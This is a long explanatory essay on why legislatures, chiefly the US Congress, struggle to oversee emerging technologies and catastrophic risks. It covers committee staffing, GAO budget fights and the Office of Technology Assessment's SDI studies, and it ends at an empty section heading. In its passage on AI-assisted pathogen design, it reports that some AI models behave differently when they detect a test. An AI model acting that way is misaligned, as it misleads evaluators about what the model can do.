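# Why legislatures struggle to oversee emerging technologies and catastrophic risks

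## What does it take for a legislature to oversee a new technology?

A national legislature deals with technology in four ways. It passes laws that permit, restrict or tax it. It funds public research, weapons and regulatory agencies. It questions the ministers or agency heads who spend that money, and it investigates when something looks wrong. Political scientists call the last two oversight, meaning a legislature's efforts to find out what the executive, and the industries it regulates, do with their money and legal powers.

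Most of this work happens in committees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025), the US House of Representatives has 20 standing committees with 104 subcommittees, and the Senate has 16 with 70. A standing committee is permanent, and chamber rules set its jurisdiction, the subjects it has the formal right to handle. It can amend bills on those subjects and recommend them to the full chamber. A select committee in Congress covers a particular subject, often one that fits no standing committee. It is often temporary and often cannot recommend bills to the full chamber. In Britain, "select committee" is the ordinary name for a scrutiny committee.

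Members of Congress rely on two kinds of staff. Personal staff work for one member and spend much of their time on constituents' problems with government agencies, which sometimes reveal a fault in a programme. Committee staff are expected to know the subject. The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts committee staff's informal contacts with officials among Congress's most effective tools. Both kinds of staff can call on support agencies. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answers their research questions, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and investigates, and the Office of Technology Assessment advised on science and technology from 1972 to 1995.

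Committees' strongest hold over agencies is funding. *Overview of the Authorization-Appropriations Process* (Heniff, 2006) describes the two steps by which the United States Congress provides it. An authorisation law creates or continues an agency or programme and permits later funding, and an appropriation law then provides the funds. Different committees write the two laws, and the first does not guarantee the second, so Congress can authorise a research programme and never pay for it. Each step also gives committees a chance to examine the agency's work. When an authorisation expires, the agency has to ask its committee for renewal. An appropriation can set the purpose, amount and period of spending and forbid particular uses. Committees also add instructions in the reports that accompany bills. These do not legally bind an agency, but one that ignores them may lose money the following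 year.

Technology assessment is the structured study, done for decision-makers, of a technology's likely effects and the policy options it raises. It is meant to give legislators information that the machinery described above does not provide. M. Anthony Mills argues in *National Review* that its early advocates wanted it not only to inform Congress but also to help it deliberate about science and technology as a democratic body and hold to account the agencies that make science policy.

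### One model, several kinds of expert

This system struggles most with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a national or global scale that would overwhelm ordinary emergency response. One example is an AI model that could help someone design a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. AI agents can also operate specialised biological software and laboratory equipment. Major developers added safeguards to some recent models because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons. How much these abilities raise the overall risk remains very uncertain, and some of them are also useful in medical research.

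Suppose a committee wants to know whether the law should put conditions on the release of such a model. A virologist can judge whether the model's advice is correct and which steps still depend on laboratory skill. This matters because the help AI gives varies from one stage of weapons development to another, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted in an October update. But the virologist probably cannot say whether testing revealed everything the model can do. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by the Australian news agency AAP. A machine-learning engineer can advise on that and on how easily a user could remove the safeguards. Neither expert is likely to know whether firms that sell synthetic DNA check their orders, which agency could compel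 them to, or how quickly public health laboratories would notice an outbreak.

The answers also depend on one another. Good screening of DNA orders might make a model with imperfect safeguards tolerable. Strict safeguards on a chatbot achieve much less if an agent can run a separate biological design tool that has none. Most biological design tools are open-weight, so anyone can download and alter them. Of 375 biological AI tools surveyed, 3% had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name.

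A committee therefore needs cross-cutting expertise, which is knowledge of several technologies or threats and the links between them. Hiring one excellent biologist does not provide it. Hiring a biologist for the health committee and an engineer for the commerce committee doesn't either, unless someone is responsible for combining their answers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a perfectly staffed committee would face a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in 1980. While a technology is young, a government could still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

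*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that little is known about a technology early on because its effects show only once people have built it into products, spread it and changed their habits around it. Control is weak later because, by then, companies, workers and users have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. Technology assessment tries to produce knowledge sooner, but the article says such exercises have rarely informed collective decisions in advance and have tended to drift towards easier questions or turn into paperwork.

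The same article gives some forty years of evidence that technologies can be controlled, although the dilemma, taken literally, would make control impossible. Governments cut pollution from cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the roads. That worked because scientists already understood the pollutants and the damage was slow enough to leave time for a correction. Nuclear power and civil aviation were harder to analyse, but competent organisations ran a limited number of plants and airlines, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. In the early 1970s, when some biologists feared that experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced from different organisms) could end in disaster, the research paused and then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Public funders had a degree of control over that work that they rarely have over a commercial product. Even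 so, this last case may have been luck, according to the article.

The article lists artificial intelligence among its difficult cases as a "weakly defined" technology. The term covers a shifting collection of capabilities, so a rule written for "artificial intelligence" can easily cover too much or too little. The pathogen example adds another difficulty. Its biological half resembles the recombinant DNA case, with laboratories and funders that a government can reach. But the AI half comes from private developers, and once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy. With cars, control lagged and then caught up, but that pattern works only when the harm can be undone.

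Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they read the remedies. These include keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose faults are cheap to correct, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. Collingridge also thought that knowledge of similar past decisions could make up for some of the missing knowledge about a new technology. A legislature can apply this advice by, for instance, putting an expiry date on an authorisation, which makes a decision about a young technology easier to revise. For AI, the 2026 safety report describes a similar problem, the "evidence dilemma". As One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarises it, waiting for perfect evidence is not always possible, and acting without enough of it has its own risks.

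### Police patrols and fire alarms

How a legislature looks for problems matters as much as when it looks. The standard account, *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), distinguishes two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activities on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. The CRS manual gives the annual budget hearings of the appropriations subcommittees as an example. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups inspect agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress.

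Fire-alarm oversight, in which outsiders alert legislators to problems, has to be set up, for example by giving those outsiders access to information or the standing to sue. Magazinnik (2020), in the lecture notes for *Introduction to the American Political Process*, explains why legislators have good reasons to prefer it once it exists. Patrols take a lot of work, since legislators must read documents, commission studies and hold hearings on agencies that may be doing nothing wrong. Members seeking re-election want credit for fixing problems that voters care about. An alarm points them to those problems, and the interest groups that raise it do most of the watching. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress had not neglected oversight.

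In *Congressional Oversight*, a Brookings Institution paper, Kamarck (2016) argues that Congress has lost the will and the capacity for "prospective oversight", which finds problems before they become crises. Kamarck cites a fall in oversight hearings, excluding those held by the appropriations committees, from 782 in the first six months of 1983 to 287 in the same months of 1997. But Selin and Moore (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, looked at a range of actions beyond hearings and found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

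A scandal at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, shows that alarms can prompt a large response, but also that relying on them can delay it. In 2014 news organisations and an inspector general reported long waits for care and the deaths of patients on waiting lists. Congress responded with bipartisan investigations and a new law. Yet a patrol by GAO had already reported serious problems with scheduling and backlogs there in March 2013, as Kamarck points out. The large response came only after the alarm a year later.

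Waiting for complaints is a defensible way to handle ordinary harms. Damage builds up before someone complains and then has to be repaired, but patrolling takes staff and time every year, across every agency, whether or not anything is wrong. If harms start small, victims can tell what hurt them, and money or a new rule can put things right, waiting will often be the more efficient policy. It may also be better at finding problems, because people who suffer from a bad programme tend to know more about it than a committee does.

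An engineered pandemic meets none of those conditions. There may be no victims until there are a great many, and most of the damage could be done before anyone complains. Before then, the people who know of a near miss probably work for the laboratory or company involved and have reasons to keep quiet. Some catastrophic risks give earlier warning. Airlines and nuclear operators carefully record small failures, and those records help people anticipate larger ones. But such reporting exists only where someone has required it or built it in beforehand, and deciding what counts as a near miss in a new technology takes the knowledge that Collingridge said would be missing.

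### Four possible faults

If legislatures oversee technologies and catastrophic risks badly, there are four main candidates for the cause.

The most familiar explanation for poor oversight is that legislatures know too little about technology. The Brennan Center's *Congress Is Woefully Unprepared to Regulate Tech* (2023), an essay from a law and policy institute, argues that Congress employs too few people who understand technology, and that inexperienced staff rely on lobbyists, who often suggest witnesses who suit their clients. If lack of knowledge is the main problem, legislators who receive good advice should act differently from those who do not.

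The same essay also gives evidence that divided responsibility is part of the problem. Between March and early July 2023, Congress held at least ten hearings on AI in eight different committees or subcommittees. Each may have learned something, but committees don't share what they learn well. The CRS manual quotes a House panel of the 1970s which found that one committee's findings are "seldom shared on a timely basis with another committee". When several committees could oversee the same area, each may also be tempted to leave the work to the others.

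Advisers cannot help a legislature analyse documents it never receives. Richardson (2019), in *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, describes how heavily Congress relies on budget requests, testimony and reports from the executive branch, much of which passes through a process that the president's budget office manages. Conflict over access to information dates back to at least 1792, when the House investigated a lost battle. President Washington handed over the papers but reserved a right to refuse any whose disclosure would injure the public. Political scientists have long disagreed about how much harm this dependence on the executive does. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and another that trusts oversight to prevent it.

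The remaining fault is that legislators have weak incentives to oversee. Kamarck repeats the political scientist Morris Fiorina's observation from the 1980s that routine oversight takes time and effort and wins few votes. The incentive to prevent disasters is even weaker, because voters do not see the ones that were avoided. Weak incentives may also cause some of the other faults. Congress draws its own committee boundaries, and the Brennan Center expects existing committees to resist new ones because they would lose power. Congress also sets its own staff budgets, and after the 1994 election a new House majority cut committee staff by a third. A legislature that wanted more experts could hire them, so its lack of knowledge may partly reflect how little its members stand to gain from expertise.

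## How much technical expertise do legislatures have?

Few members of the United States Congress have worked in science or engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists the occupations that members declared at the start of the 2025–2026 Congress. Among 541 members and delegates, it lists 10 engineers, 2 physicists, 2 chemists and 1 geologist, less than 3% of the total. It also lists 20 physicians and 5 former software executives, while 31% of representatives and 47% of senators have practised law. The number of engineers depends on the definition. Nine House members declared engineering as an occupation, but the U.S. House of Representatives Library's *Engineers in the United States House of Representatives* (2025), which counts by degree, names at least 12.

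In Britain, the Royal Statistical Society tested MPs on basic probability. It asked roughly 100 of them for the probability of getting two heads from two coin tosses, which is one in four. In 2011, 40% answered correctly, and when the survey was repeated about ten years later, 52% did. With samples that small, chance could account for much of the improvement. MPs need the same arithmetic to judge how likely it is that two independent safeguards will both fail.

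These numbers matter less because legislators aren't supposed to be experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that a representative legislature is made up of amateurs by design, because its members come from different backgrounds and speak for different communities. He sees the real task as giving them professional support. In a parliamentary system, civil servants in the executive develop much of the policy. Congress writes its own laws, so it depends more on the people it employs.

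### Staff moved out of the committees

The House employs slightly more people than it did in the 1970s, but far fewer of them work for committees. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the names in House telephone directories:

| Year | Committee staff | Staff in members' offices | Leadership staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,891 | 6,556 | 62 |
| 1992 | 2,233 | 6,932 | 106 |
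| 1995 | 1,258 | 6,502 | 125 |
| 2023 | 1,170 | 6,680 | 188 |

Directories miss some people and list others twice, so small changes in these figures mean little. The fall in committee staff is too large to be explained by these errors. Most of it came in 1995, when staff were cut after the majority changed, and no later majority reversed it. Petersen suggests the decline may reflect a shift from collective work, such as legislation and investigations, to the individual work of members' offices, such as helping constituents and political activity.

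The committees that deal with technology lost staff too. According to the Brennan Center, the staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. Petersen found 44 staff there in 2023, split between the two parties and covering subjects from space flight to energy research. The armed services committee had 56.

Members' offices can't easily supply the missing expertise. The average House office had 15 staff in 2023, about eight of them in Washington, including those who manage the member's diary and deal with the press. In a 2016 survey, a legislative director wrote that a newly elected member had wanted experts on most issues but found that the budget made this impossible. Only 2% of congressional staff have a PhD, according to the Brennan Center. This is a crude measure, since a good programmer may not have a doctorate, but it suggests that specialist training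 is rare.

Pay is part of the reason Congress struggles to hire and keep technical experts. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024* (2025) puts median pay for a legislative assistant in a member's office at $78,605, in 2025 dollars. For a professional staff member on a committee, the job closest to that of a subject specialist, it was $120,873, about 7% less in real terms than the year before. People who understand frontier AI can earn far more elsewhere, often with company stock as well. The Brennan Center blames inadequate pay, among other things, for high turnover. One respondent to the 2016 survey described a job in Congress as "less a career and more a stepping stone".

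### The support agencies

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) had 609 employees in 2015, over 27% fewer than in 1994, according to the Brennan Center. CRS also stopped lending its experts to committees, which had been one of the simplest ways for a committee to get a specialist for a few months.

GAO is several times larger. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO issued 671 products and testified 46 times before 31 committees and subcommittees in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025 (Brown 2026, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology team to do some of the work of the closed Office of Technology Assessment. The team grew from 49 people to 157 by August 2023, according to the Brennan Center.

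Brown also listed GAO's 44 technology assessments since 2019, finished or under way, on subjects from fusion energy to cloud seeding. Eight have artificial intelligence in the title, including one on drug development, and a separate assessment covers the origins of pandemics. Judging by the titles, none deals with the use of AI to design a pathogen. So GAO has studied related subjects, but a committee that wanted to know how they fit together would have to ask for a new study or work it out itself.

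### The fights over GAO's budget

In 2025 and 2026 House Republicans tried twice to make the Government Accountability Office (GAO) much smaller, for reasons that had little to do with technology. Besides auditing and advising, GAO decides whether a president has unlawfully withheld money that Congress appropriated. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts such withholding and lets GAO sue over it. By mid-2025 GAO had nearly 40 open investigations into whether the Trump administration was breaking that law.

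GAO had asked for $933 million for fiscal 2026. In June 2025 a House appropriations subcommittee voted 6–4 to cut the agency's budget from $811.9 million to about $415 million, the trade news site MeriTalk reported. A Democratic member said this would eliminate 2,200 jobs. Republican leaders wrote in their summary of the bill that the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives", while Democrats called it retaliation for the investigations.

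The Republican explanation is hard to reconcile with GAO's spending, at least 95% of which, according to Brown, goes to work that Congress requests or requires by law. The Democratic explanation gained support the following year, when the House bill also included a provision to bar GAO's head from suing under the 1974 law without specific permission from Congress. GAO has sued under that law once, against President Ford, according to the Project On Government Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that opposed the cuts.

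Congress rejected the 2025 proposal and gave GAO $811.9 million again for fiscal 2026, but the flat budget left GAO to absorb rising pay and health insurance costs. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reported that almost 200 employees left after the fight, and that the group that runs GAO's own computer systems was hit particularly hard. Brown warned a House subcommittee that GAO might take longer to start new work.

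For fiscal 2027, Brown asked for an appropriation of $860 million for GAO, $48 million (5.9%) more than the year before. This would support 3,210 staff, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. Staff numbers would be lower despite the larger appropriation partly because GAO expects its other income, such as fees and one-off funds for particular audits, to fall by $41 million, leaving less than 1% more to spend in total.

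On April 30, 2026, the House subcommittee instead approved a $200 million cut, which would have eliminated about 1,000 jobs. The full House committee advanced the bill in May, but the Senate did not agree to it. *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026) reported that the Senate committee's Republican chair, Susan Collins, proposed the full $860 million in November and left out the limit on lawsuits.

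The Senate's position then prevailed in negotiations. On December 8, appropriators from both chambers released a joint text that would give GAO $861 million, according to *Appropriators Offer Much Stronger Leg Branch Bill in CR* (Nehls, 2026). The text is part of the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would fund Congress and its agencies for the whole fiscal year while keeping most of the government on temporary funding until March 19, 2027. Both chambers still had to pass it. If they do, GAO will avoid the cut but still shrink, because the figure is almost exactly what it requested for a smaller workforce.

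GAO's science team played no part in this. When a legislature puts its technology advisers in the same agency as the staff who oversee spending, the advisers get to work within a large, established institution, but they are also at risk whenever the agency annoys a president whose party controls a chamber.

The same text would reverse some of the decline in committee staff. Nehls reports that House committees would get nearly $320 million, compared with $216 million in the earlier House bill, and that members' office budgets would rise by $225 million over the previous year. Not all of this is for salaries, and individual members and committee chairs would decide whether to spend any of it on engineers. Rosa DeLauro, who is due to take over the House appropriations committee in January, has talked about expanding its capacity to investigate.

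### Who fills the gap

Congress relies on outside experts when it lacks its own. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him with some version of "my boss wants to do something on AI" and no further direction. The foundation trains mid-career staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University runs an annual AI boot camp for congressional staff.

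Other programmes supply the experts themselves. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. Harvard's Belfer Center classes fellows and detailees (staff on loan from another employer) as a hybrid resource. They work for the member in the member's office, but only temporarily. An office that relies on a fellow may therefore have to rebuild its expertise when the fellowship ends.

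Companies have the most to spend. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though only part of that money went on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Companies also sponsor staff briefings, which reflect the sponsors' interests.

The worry is capture, meaning that an industry comes to shape the rules meant to restrain it. A company can answer every question accurately and still shape the rules by deciding which risks a committee hears about first. Some critics have the same worry about fellowships because of their links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if skilled people then stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on the technology sector for "brain power" that it could hire itself.

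Defenders of using outside experts reply that legislatures often have nobody else to ask. Many of the people who best understand frontier AI work for the companies that build it. The field changes every few months, so an engineer who left industry five years ago to join a committee may be out of date without realizing it. A legislature that refused to listen to interested parties would know less about what the newest systems can do, and its rules would probably be worse.

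This reply is a convincing argument for listening to companies, but a much weaker one against having someone in-house to check what they say. Between 2005 and 2011 Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" for the southern border, a system of sensors, radars and cameras built by Boeing. The Brennan Center recounts that signs of technical trouble were visible by 2007, but apparently nobody raised them in the oversight process. In testimony that year, Boeing promised "proven technology". The system had not been adequately tested and did not work properly, and the government cancelled it in 2011. Congress needed someone to ask for the test results and understand them, which would not have required knowing more about radar than Boeing's engineers did.

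The same division of labour could work for AI. Only a developer's staff can say what an unreleased model did in recent tests, but someone with a few years of relevant experience can ask how the developer ran those tests, what it left out and whether a rival lab would agree. Kosar similarly argues that Congress can realistically recruit people who are well ahead of the average legislator, if not at the cutting edge. Governments can recruit people closer to the cutting edge if they pay more. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute, which is part of the executive, not Parliament, from the usual civil service pay limits, and the institute has attracted top researchers.

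Outside advice is also less useful when each party gets it from its own sources. A company briefing or think-tank paper may be accurate, but it doesn't give the two parties a common starting point. Kosar, who used to work at CRS, noticed that after he moved to a think tank on the right, staff from the right came to him to work out ideas within their own worldview. In one study that the Brennan Center cites, even the most ideological congressional staff trusted the support agencies twice as much as outside groups that shared their politics.

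### Access and absorption

A legislature can have access to experts without being able to use their advice. Researchers who study companies use the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to recognise which outside knowledge matters, understand it and apply it. A committee might receive excellent memos from a virologist and a machine-learning engineer, but it will learn much less than the memos contain if no one on the staff has a free week and enough background to put the two together.

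The best-known evidence comes from a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices. *State of the Congress* (Goldschmidt, 2017) reported that 81% of senior staff thought access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise within the legislative branch was very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with it. People often cite these figures as proof that Congress severely lacks expertise.

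A further 44% were somewhat satisfied, according to Brookings, and only 19% were dissatisfied to any degree. Respondents were much less happy with their ability to use expertise. Only 15% were very satisfied with staff knowledge and skills, and just 6% were very satisfied with the time and resources members had to understand and deliberate on policy. These answers suggest that Congress lacks time and skilled staff more than it lacks advice.

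The survey has limits. The foundation received 184 responses, and about 130 people answered these questions. They worked in members' offices, so the results leave out committee staff, who handle most of the technical detail. The question also covered policy expertise of every kind, and a chief of staff might be very happy with CRS's work on pensions but not know whom to ask about gene synthesis.

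Newer surveys seem to show first a fall and then a rapid recovery. The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship* reports that 12% of staff were very satisfied with access to expertise in early 2022, and 32% in late 2023. The foundation says credit probably belongs to a House committee on modernising Congress, which made about 200 recommendations. That may be right, but the two surveys had very different respondents. The 2022 survey used a hand-picked panel of 128 respected staff, two-thirds of whom had worked in Congress for more than ten years (Goldschmidt 2022, *State of the Congress 2022*). For the later survey, the foundation invited about 2,700 people, and 138 (5%) replied.

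The 2016 and 2023 percentages were also calculated differently. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) excludes neutral and "don't know" answers, which makes the remaining shares larger. Treating the 2016 answers the same way raises the 24% to about 28%, close to the 32% of 2023. With so few respondents, this difference shows no clear change over seven years, even though GAO's science team tripled in size over that period. In the 2023 survey, 81% of those with an opinion said the demands of the job overwhelmed them.

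More advice may therefore do little for a committee whose staff cannot keep up with what they already receive. GAO seems aware of the problem. It condenses complex subjects into two-page summaries and holds weekly sessions on science and technology in a House office building. These help a busy generalist follow a debate, but they are less useful for drafting a testing requirement for AI developers or judging whether a company's objection to one is sound. That work takes someone on the committee's own staff with the training to follow the argument and the time to pursue it.

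## What did the Office of Technology Assessment do, and why has it not come back?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was Congress's most ambitious attempt to employ its own technical experts. Congress created it in 1972, largely because members no longer trusted what the executive branch told them about technology.

Members of Congress worried early on about the cost of new technology. In the 1960s the armed forces asked for more and more of it, and NASA's budget climbed from $500 million to $1.9 billion in two years, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, a fact sheet from a group that wants OTA back. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said Congress was not a rubber stamp for the executive but had far fewer resources for judging such plans. By 1970 members also faced disputes over missile defences,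 a supersonic airliner and the future of the Apollo programme. The Johnson administration had misled them about Vietnam, and many suspected that other official figures were slanted too. A leading Republican on the science committee complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to *Science and Congress*, a history of OTA in The New Atlantis.

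The idea of technology assessment came from worries about the environment, but Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, concluded that Congress created OTA mainly because it wanted advice independent of the executive. OTA's founders were therefore trying to fix two problems: members knew too little, and much of what they knew came from the officials they were supposed to check.

The management writer Peter Drucker thought nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology, and said OTA was sure "to be a fiasco". Other critics predicted an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry. Some members of Congress worried that it would duplicate the work of existing agencies, an objection that came up again when Congress closed OTA and is still made today.

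### How OTA worked

A Technology Assessment Board of twelve members of Congress ran OTA. The board had three members from each party in each chamber, and its chair alternated between the chambers. It appointed the director and approved each full study. A separate council, made up of outside experts and the heads of CRS and GAO, gave advice.

Most studies began with a request from a committee chair, who needed the agreement of the committee's senior minority member. OTA's staff often suggested a subject to committee staff before the formal request was made. *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner 1984), a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes how OTA then carried out a study. A small team did the work, and a panel of 12 to 20 scientists, engineers and representatives of industry, labour and consumers usually met three times to criticise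 it. Contractors wrote parts of the study. As many as 75 to 100 outsiders, including the agencies and companies it affected, might review a draft. The team could reject their comments, but the board received a memo listing the main criticisms and OTA's answers before it decided whether to release the report.

After its first assessment, OTA stopped recommending policies. It set out several options, explained the likely consequences of each and left members to choose. In Statecraft's interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, Peter Blair, a former assistant director, says OTA tried to stay out of arguments about values. Such a report could help both sides of a committee, though someone still had to decide which options to include.

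OTA's 1983 polygraph study shows its method at its best. A committee asked OTA whether lie detectors worked. OTA reviewed all the available research and did no experiments of its own. It found no scientific support for using polygraphs to screen employees. In criminal investigations, the tests did better than chance, but their error rates could be significant. In 1988 Congress passed a law that strictly limited employers' use of the tests, and The New Atlantis credits OTA's findings with much of the influence on the law.

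At its peak, OTA had around 140 permanent staff and a budget of $22 million (about $37 million in 2019 dollars), according to *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020), a Harvard paper on how to rebuild the office. OTA produced about 750 reports over its lifetime, according to the American Institute of Physics. Full assessments took 18 months on average and cost roughly half a million dollars each.

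OTA's staff also helped after a report came out. When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees could ask OTA's team how a provision would affect a particular state. Senator Ted Stevens, a Republican on the board, called them "shared staff". This help solves part of the absorption problem described earlier, because someone who has just spent a year and a half on a subject can answer a question about it in an afternoon.

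Politics influenced OTA at first, even though its board was split evenly between the parties. Board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977 the first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly, amid reports that Senator Edward Kennedy, the Democratic chair of the board, had pushed him out to make room for an aide. Both men denied this, but a Republican quit the board and called it a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor, took control of hiring. He later recalled telling a senator who threatened to halve the budget that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. OTA's reputation improved after that, but some suspicion that it was a Democratic institution remained.

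### The missile-defence studies

OTA's hardest test was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed covered interceptors and beam weapons, many of them based in space. Congress had to decide how much to spend on it, but the Pentagon, the weapons laboratories and their contractors held nearly all the technical information.

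OTA expected a request, so it commissioned a paper from Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked at OTA and later became secretary of defence. Carter and Peter Sharfman, who ran OTA's international security programme, had security clearances that let them attend briefings on the design of specific nuclear weapons. According to Warner, no member's personal aides had clearances that high, and only a handful of committee staff did. In October 1983 Carter spent three days at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on an X-ray laser called Excalibur.

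Two senators on the foreign relations committee, a Republican and a Democrat, asked OTA to publish *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) in time for a hearing. In the paper, Carter judged the prospect of a successful beam-weapon defence "so remote" that neither public expectations nor national policy should rest on it. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing errors and false conclusions. OTA's director, John Gibbons, sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three reviewers: a physicist, a retired Air Force general and a former under secretary of defence. All three advised against withdrawing it. Warner calls all three unsympathetic to strategic defence, but gives evidence only for the physicist, Charles Townes.

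The complaints about procedure were better founded. The board never reviewed the paper, because OTA treated it as a background paper, not a formal assessment. It cost $29,700, and the director would have needed the board's approval at $30,000. An Army office that informally reviewed the draft warned that it contained sensitive material belonging to the Department of Energy and the SDI office, but OTA apparently asked neither to clear it. Whether the paper revealed any secrets remained unsettled. The Pentagon was reluctant to press the matter because it would have had to point out the sensitive passages in public.

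Warner did not want to abolish OTA. His proposals included board approval for every publication, more balanced panels and an appendix for comments from the agency concerned. Stevens was more worried, and told Gibbons that taking up such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office.

A full assessment followed at the request of the House armed services and Senate foreign relations committees. Its advisory panel included Carter and Frederick Seitz, who had signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) set out the arguments of supporters and opponents, then gave its own findings. OTA found that the United States could not assure the survival of its population if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. Defending missile silos was much more feasible, but OTA did not know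 whether it was the best way to protect them. No one could yet say how effective an affordable system would be. Administration officials by then appeared to agree with the first finding, so it was less critical of them than it sounded.

Congress then used an appropriations law to require a third study, on whether SDI was technically feasible and whether the system could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology. House and Senate negotiators added a question about software. The law called for a classified study and an unclassified version.

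OTA delivered the classified study in August 1987. The public version did not appear until the following spring because OTA and the Pentagon could not agree on what it could include. SDI office staff helped revise it and agreed that the result contained no secrets, but the Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, on how an enemy might evade or attack the system. The published version, OTA's *SDI* (1988), therefore contains only those chapters' contents pages and main conclusions. OTA protested that adversaries would learn nothing new from the missing chapters, and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". Congress had an answer on whether the system could survive an attack, but outside experts could not check the reasoning behind it.

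The software finding caused the most argument. Even the first stage of the planned system would need hundreds of satellites to work together automatically. Its computers would have to follow hundreds of thousands of objects and choose targets too quickly for people to take much part. Large, complex software, such as that of the American long-distance telephone network, had become dependable only through long use and repair. A missile defence would have no such history, because its first full use would be in a nuclear war. Simulations could not replace that experience, since OTA did not see how anyone could collect real data on mass missile launches, the effects of nuclear explosions on sensors, or the tricks an enemy would choose. It therefore saw a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure in the first battle, and defined such a failure as a loss of at least 90% of the system's performance.

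The SDI office replied that the software problems were manageable and that tests could be good enough. It said the United States had deployed other weapons, including the Minuteman missile, without testing the complete system. OTA partly accepted this comparison, and noted that the United States and the Soviet Union already relied on nuclear forces they had never used in war to deter each other. It also acknowledged that an unreliable defence might deter an attack, because the Soviet Union could not be sure the defence would fail. But a country that changed its whole nuclear strategy to depend on the system would need more confidence that it would work.

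The public argument obscured some of this. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically, although OTA had meant only that the chance was large enough to take seriously. A later item in the same paper, *The World* (1988), came closer with "might fail", referring to the software. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* included the finding in a discussion of critics' "incorrect assertions".

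The threat to the satellites that most concerned the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was nuclear weapons launched from the ground. The Soviet Union had deployed fast nuclear interceptors around Moscow more than 15 years earlier and could probably adapt newer missiles to attack satellites by the mid-1990s. The SDI office answered that shielding, manoeuvring, decoys and shooting back could together protect enough of the system. OTA also found that neither the office nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had comparable defences in space, even though Congress had specifically asked about an enemy with comparable technology.

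Congress kept funding the research, but the United States never deployed the first stage. It is hard to give OTA much credit for that, because even before the 1988 report the programme had received only a fraction of the money that a government panel thought necessary to judge its feasibility, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before deployment could have begun. The studies did put the programme's claims, the objections and the official replies in one public document, which a committee could have used to ask for the missing analysis.

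### Why Congress closed it

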